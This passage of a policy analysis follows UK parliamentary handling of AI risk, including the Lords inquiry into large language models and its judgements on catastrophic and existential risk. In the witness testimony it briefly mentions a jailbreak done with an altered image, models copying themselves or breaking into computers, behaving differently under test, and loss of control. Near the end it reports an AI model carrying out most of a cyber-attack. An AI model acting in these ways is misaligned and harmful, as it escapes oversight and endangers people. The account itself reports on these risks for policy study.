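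Several peers who had addressed extinction in July did not return to it. Lord Watson, who had said that AI "could destroy us", spoke about physics and the shortage of people trained in it. Lord Rees spoke about schools and universities. Lord Bilimoria, who had called existential risk frightening, mentioned AI mainly to describe a new master's degree. Viscount Chandos called the summit "at best a score draw", partly because ministers had left out workers' representatives. Peers were also debating broadcasting, football and gambling that day, so their silence on extinction may mean little. Lord Parkinson, who closed for the government, discussed AI as a source of disinformation and as an industry that needed skilled workers (Hansard, 2023).

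### Lord Holmes's bill

Eight days later Lord Holmes, a Conservative, introduced a private member's bill on AI. A member who is not a minister can propose such a bill, but it rarely becomes law without government support.

Holmes wanted an AI Authority to monitor how Britain used and regulated AI. SCL's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023) lists the principles that regulation would have to follow, the same five as in the White Paper. Organisations that developed, deployed or used AI would have to be open about it and test it thoroughly. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Bill proposes an AI Authority*, each business would also appoint an AI officer to make sure that it used AI safely, ethically and without bias and, as far as practicable, that its data was unbiased.

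The bill was mainly about ordinary harms. A recruitment firm that bought a program to sort job applications would have needed an AI officer, as would a company training the world's most powerful model. Unlike the committee's bill, it would have placed duties directly on developers, but these dealt with matters such as bias in data, a minor concern for anyone who fears extinction. In his speech on 14 November, Holmes had called for people to control their own data and for developers to publish what they used for training. He thought AI was at the top of its "hype cycle", and had similarly complained in July about exaggerated fears.

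Other peers who wanted regulation that month made similar arguments. Lord Browne, who had called AI "a potentially existential risk" in July, now said that companies needed certainty and would otherwise follow American and European rules. Viscount Colville asked who would regulate employers that let an algorithm dismiss people. Clement-Jones was concerned about data rights and fake recordings of politicians. Baroness Jones was unusual in citing terrorist weapons as a reason to regulate.

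They may have found ordinary harms more useful in argument. Ministers already agreed that frontier AI might be dangerous and could point to the summit and the institute, but they had less to offer an author whose books had been used to train a model. At least one peer who feared extinction was interested in the bill, since Lord Fairfax was among the 21 speakers UK Parliament listed for a debate on it.

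### Donelan before the committee, 13 December

Donelan gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee five weeks after her statement. The transcript has 67 numbered questions on AI, and the last 15 are about elections and deepfakes. Neither she nor any MP mentioned extinction or loss of control.

Donelan confirmed that there would be no AI bill that session. Clark asked how innovation could suffer from a one-clause bill telling regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles. She did not explain how it could, but said it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on just that aspect of AI and leave out the rest. This was a fair criticism of the committee's bill, but it was an argument for a broader bill, which she had also ruled out for that session.

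Graham Stringer asked whether the department had begun checking for gaps in regulators' powers. Donelan said it was doing so all the time, because any single analysis might be out of date within months. Clark compared AI with Covid and said that a government which doesn't know where a threat will come from should prepare systematically. Metcalfe sided with ministers, saying that everyone was running around shouting "Legislate, legislate" without explaining what the law should do.

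Donelan relied on the AI Safety Institute for frontier AI. She said it had already evaluated existing models and would be ready for the next ones, which she expected within six months. She contrasted this with the European Union's AI Office, which would not be fully working for two or three years. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked about conflicts of interest at the institute. The department's top official, Sarah Munby, said the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had agreed to sell his relevant investments, but she did not promise to publish the details.

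Nobody asked Donelan what she would do if the institute found a model dangerous and the company released it anyway. The testing agreement gave ministers no legal power to stop a release. They could complain in public or ask allies to put pressure on the company, which might work if the company cared about its reputation.

Donelan's main reason for waiting was that governments had to understand the risks before they could legislate well. That is persuasive for detailed rules about what a model must not be able to do, because Mian had told the committee that researchers were still learning how to evaluate models. It is less persuasive for a short law requiring companies to take the tests they had already accepted, because ministers already knew enough about the danger to ask for those tests and therefore to make them compulsory. A legal duty might have made companies less open with the institute,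 but Donelan did not argue that.

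## The Lords inquiry into large language models, July 2023 to February 2024

While the Commons committee was finishing its list of twelve challenges, Baroness Stowell's Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023). It heard from 41 expert witnesses, reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence and published its report on 2 February 2024. The Commons committee had asked ministers to address the existential challenge without saying how likely it was, but the Lords committee gave likelihoods and dates.

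### Three years and one kind of AI

Stowell had told the House in July that she wanted to separate hype from reality, and she kept the inquiry narrow. UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Large language models*, gives its scope as "the next 1–3 years". At the first hearing, on 12 September, Stowell said that members wanted to look at "the here and now", according to the transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023).

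These limits made sense because forecasts about AI become unreliable quickly and ministers can act on advice about the next three years. But the limits also largely determined in advance what the committee could find about superintelligence. Few people in 2023 expected superintelligence by 2026, and the inquiry covered only language models, which might be just one component of a superintelligent system. A peer who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone in 2040 could have agreed that there was almost no danger in those three years.

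The committee's specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. In the House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Lord Griffiths, a Labour member of the committee, said that Wooldridge had urged the committee at the outset to focus on the positive side of the technology and not dwell on the negatives. Griffiths said he had disagreed.

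Some of the first witnesses looked more than three years ahead. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, said that if he had to choose, he would call the technology underhyped. He said the computing power given to a model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade and might grow up to another million-fold in the next. Investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion.

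Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, said there was no "form of universal intelligence that can ever dominate", and that human intelligence was just one form. This is a reason to doubt that minds can be ranked on a single scale. It gives less reason to dismiss the danger, because a system worse than people at many things could still defeat them if it were better at strategy and persuasion.

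### What Blunsom and Russell disagreed about

At the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's session on 19 September 2023, Stowell asked Phil Blunsom to place language models between "limited" and "existential" risk (*Large language models*, 2023). The other witnesses were the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Lyric Jain of the anti-disinformation company Logically, and Chris Anley of the cyber-security firm NCC Group.

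Stowell had used "existential" loosely, so Blunsom began by defining it as a risk of human extinction. He put language models in the limited category. He did not think they posed an existential risk strong enough to need a national response on the level of nuclear proliferation or climate change. He mentioned scenarios in which a superintelligence wipes out humanity, but did not say whether he found them plausible.

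Russell said he "would not completely disagree" about the models of the day. He called language models a piece of the puzzle, but did not think they were on the direct path to superintelligence. He thought the biggest missing piece was the ability to make and carry out long-term plans in the real world, which a system would need to overcome human resistance. Some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. Russell was more conservative, but could not say with certainty that it would take more than 20.

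Russell said AI still lacked the ability to plan in layers, as people do when they decide to attend a committee meeting at the House of Lords and only later decide which foot to move first. He illustrated the problem with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by looking 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond would cover less than a tenth of a second in that many steps. Russell said that understanding how to plan in layers would make AI far more useful and far more dangerous.

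This obstacle is more serious for robots than for software. A language model already works with ideas like "attend the meeting", and it has no motors to control if it acts through a computer. By November 2024, Stowell herself was telling peers that models were becoming more able to work autonomously.

When Stowell asked what an existential risk would look like, Russell described two kinds. In the first, a system pursues an objective that people gave it, with consequences nobody wanted, such as using up the oxygen in the atmosphere. The second could happen without a single superintelligence. Russell said fairly simple pricing algorithms had learned to collude without communicating. He said chatbots talking to hundreds of millions of people might similarly make Western countries and China more hostile to each other, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Griffiths told him, "It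 frightened the life out of me."

The second scenario is more speculative than Russell made it sound. The pricing algorithms were rewarded for profit, and high prices are profitable, but he did not explain what would lead chatbots to promote hostility between nations. Still, the scenario doesn't depend on long-term planning, so the weakness he had identified in language models would not prevent it.

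Baroness Harding, a Conservative, then asked to "bring us back to the more immediate risks", meaning those of the next one to three years. Jain talked about cheap disinformation. Anley said language models had so far helped cyber-attackers only a little.

Russell used the question to criticise how companies make models safe. He said trainers in effect say "bad dog" when a model answers something it shouldn't, but his group had found that an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower could make a model answer anything. He wanted developers to prove safety first, as the builders of nuclear plants must, and doubted that they could guarantee a model would not copy itself. He proposed disqualifying any system that copied itself or broke into other computers during testing, and recalling any that did so after release. If the guarantee is as hard to give as he thought, requiring it might amount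 to a ban on the most advanced models. Banning the two behaviours is more practical because testers can check for them, though a system might behave differently under test.

### A thousand deaths, or everyone

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), its final report, treated catastrophic and existential risk separately:

| | Catastrophic risk | Existential risk |
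|---|---|---|
| Definition | More than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage | A global threat to human life |
| Within three years | Not likely, but possible | Almost certain not to happen |
| Within ten years | No estimate | Highly likely not to happen |
| Main advice | Find warning signs and make safety tests compulsory | Monitor it, without being distracted from nearer risks and opportunities |

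The committee took its threshold for a catastrophe, more than 1,000 deaths, from the government's National Risk Register. That is high compared with the 93 people killed by terrorism in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021, but far below the death toll of a pandemic or a major war. The category therefore covers events of very different sizes, from an attack that kills 1,001 people to a plague that kills a million.

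The committee described three ways a catastrophe might happen. Someone might use a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, though they would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities. More advanced models might carry out destructive cyber-attacks with little supervision. Companies might also connect models to water, gas or electricity systems, where a sudden failure would be hard to fix because nobody understood how the model worked.

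Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that there were no agreed warning signs for such catastrophes. Members called this an "intelligence blind spot". They asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of how a catastrophe might happen and what the warning signs would be. They also asked it to encourage systems that were safe by design, as Russell had recommended, and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies. This was stronger than anything the Commons committee had proposed in August, and it addressed a weakness in the Bletchley testing agreement, which companies could abandon at any time.

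The committee was much less worried about extinction. It accepted that people might lose control of AI in either of the ways the government's Bletchley discussion paper had described, but found no consensus on how likely this was in the long term. Its summary nevertheless called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated".

The evidence doesn't support that word. Blunsom had talked about language models, and Russell had refused to rule out the missing abilities arriving within 20 years. The committee quoted Russell's 20-year figure but left out his colleagues' estimate of five years. It also cited surveys of people in the industry that gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, which is a weak basis for confidence about the decade, even though such AI might be harmless.

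The committee also worded the likelihoods oddly. It said there was a "remote chance" of existential risks materialising, and that they were "highly likely" not to do so within ten years. British intelligence analysts use these phrases on a fixed scale, where a "remote chance" is up to about 5% and "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. Read that way, the committee put the chance of an existential disaster at no more than 5% overall but at 10% to 20% within ten years, which is impossible. It may have been using the words more casually, but then readers can learn little from them about how large a risk it was asking ministers to treat as a distraction.

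In December 2023 a separate Lords committee had published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. It dealt mainly with military and legal questions, such as how much control people must have over a weapon and whether its use would comply with the laws of war. It came closest to the subject of extinction when it called for a ban on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. The Communications and Digital Committee cited the report's discussion when warning that people might come to rely on AI's judgement in nuclear strategy. Trusting AI too much in this way would be dangerous even if the AI were not superintelligent and had no goals of its own.

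### Had ministers gone too far on safety?

The committee thought the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". In April 2023 ministers had told the taskforce to build up Britain's AI capability and encourage adoption of the technology. By September they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and disbanded two groups of advisers with broader interests. In November it became the AI Safety Institute. Dame Wendy Hall, who had told MPs in February that Britain must not slow down, now told peers that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

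Members wanted a more positive vision of language models, more support for companies and universities, and ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers. They argued that Britain could not lead on safety without a strong industry, because people learn many of the necessary skills by building models. This is a good argument for training more engineers, but it doesn't show that the government was putting too much effort into safety.

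Ministers' spending suggests that the government had not abandoned opportunity. The committee's own figures show that ministers had announced £1.4 billion for computing power in 2023, while the institute was due to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade. The two sums overlap in purpose, because safety researchers would use some of the computers. McLean told the committee that the government's work remained balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. The committee had a stronger case about the rhetoric, and Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, promised to talk "with equal emphasis about safety and innovation" in future.

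The committee said the blind spot about warning signs of a catastrophe needed "immediate attention". But finding those signs is high-stakes safety work, so the committee's demand for a "rebalance" gave ministers a reason to give it less priority, even though they could have done it and supported start-ups as well.

### The government's reply

Donelan (2024) sent Stowell the government's response on 17 April, with a letter agreeing that language models would bring change comparable to the invention of the internet. Stowell (2024) replied on 2 May that she was pleased ministers shared the committee's view of "the stakes, trends and overarching approach".

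Their main disagreement was over copyright. Stowell called the government's work on it "inadequate and deteriorating", according to the House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to large language model report*. In another letter, dated 16 May and published by UK Parliament, Donelan defended a "balanced strategic approach" and said the institute was not a regulator. She welcomed the committee's recognition of the government's work on safety tests, but did not say whether the tests would become compulsory. She did not mention catastrophic or existential risk in the letter.

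### After the third year

Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, when Labour was in government. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, complained that only seven of its 259 paragraphs covered existential risk. He also found it "not very reassuring" that the danger lay more than three years away, since he expected to be alive then. The paragraph count proves little, and he left out the committee's judgement about the next decade. But he was right to object to the report's statement that "we hope concerns about existential risk will decline", since concern can also decline because people stop thinking about a problem they haven't solved.

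Lord Knight, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that an AI catastrophe was not imminent but objected that the risk still needed a regulatory response. He said AI "could pose an extinction risk to humanity" and that superintelligent systems would be far more dangerous than existing ones.

Knight's argument shows the weakness of a three-year horizon, because whether to begin preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger might arrive. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, had given the committee the example of in vitro fertilisation at its first hearing. The first IVF birth was in 1978, and Parliament did not pass its law on embryology until 1990. If rules for superintelligence also took 12 years, a government that began work on them three years before the danger arrived would finish nine years too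 late.

The committee warned that early rules may suit the wrong technology, citing the nineteenth-century law that made somebody walk ahead of a motor car with a red flag. That is a reason not to write detailed rules in a hurry, but it doesn't justify putting off research. The warning signs and safe designs the committee asked for would have helped with later systems too.

In early 2024 the committee thought that AI agents able to carry out sophisticated cyber-attacks semi-autonomously did not yet exist, though it would not rule out sudden progress. Less than two years after the report, an Anthropic model carried out most of a state-sponsored cyber-attack, which Baroness Foster described to peers in January 2026. The attack was not a catastrophe by the committee's definition, so the three-year forecast about deaths still held, but the technology had moved quickly towards one of the dangers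 the committee had listed.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, told Strasburger that experts hotly debated the existential threat. He quoted Yann LeCun, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", and Geoffrey Hinton, who thought it was time to confront the danger. He said a central team would consider whether "autonomous harm" might emerge in the long term. He also promised binding rules for the few companies building the most advanced models, aimed at systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today". On safety tests, however, he defended the voluntary arrangement that the committee had called naïve.

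Concern had not declined by January 2026, although the committee had hoped it would. According to Westminster Brief, Lord Hunt quoted a warning from the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" when he asked ministers about superintelligence.
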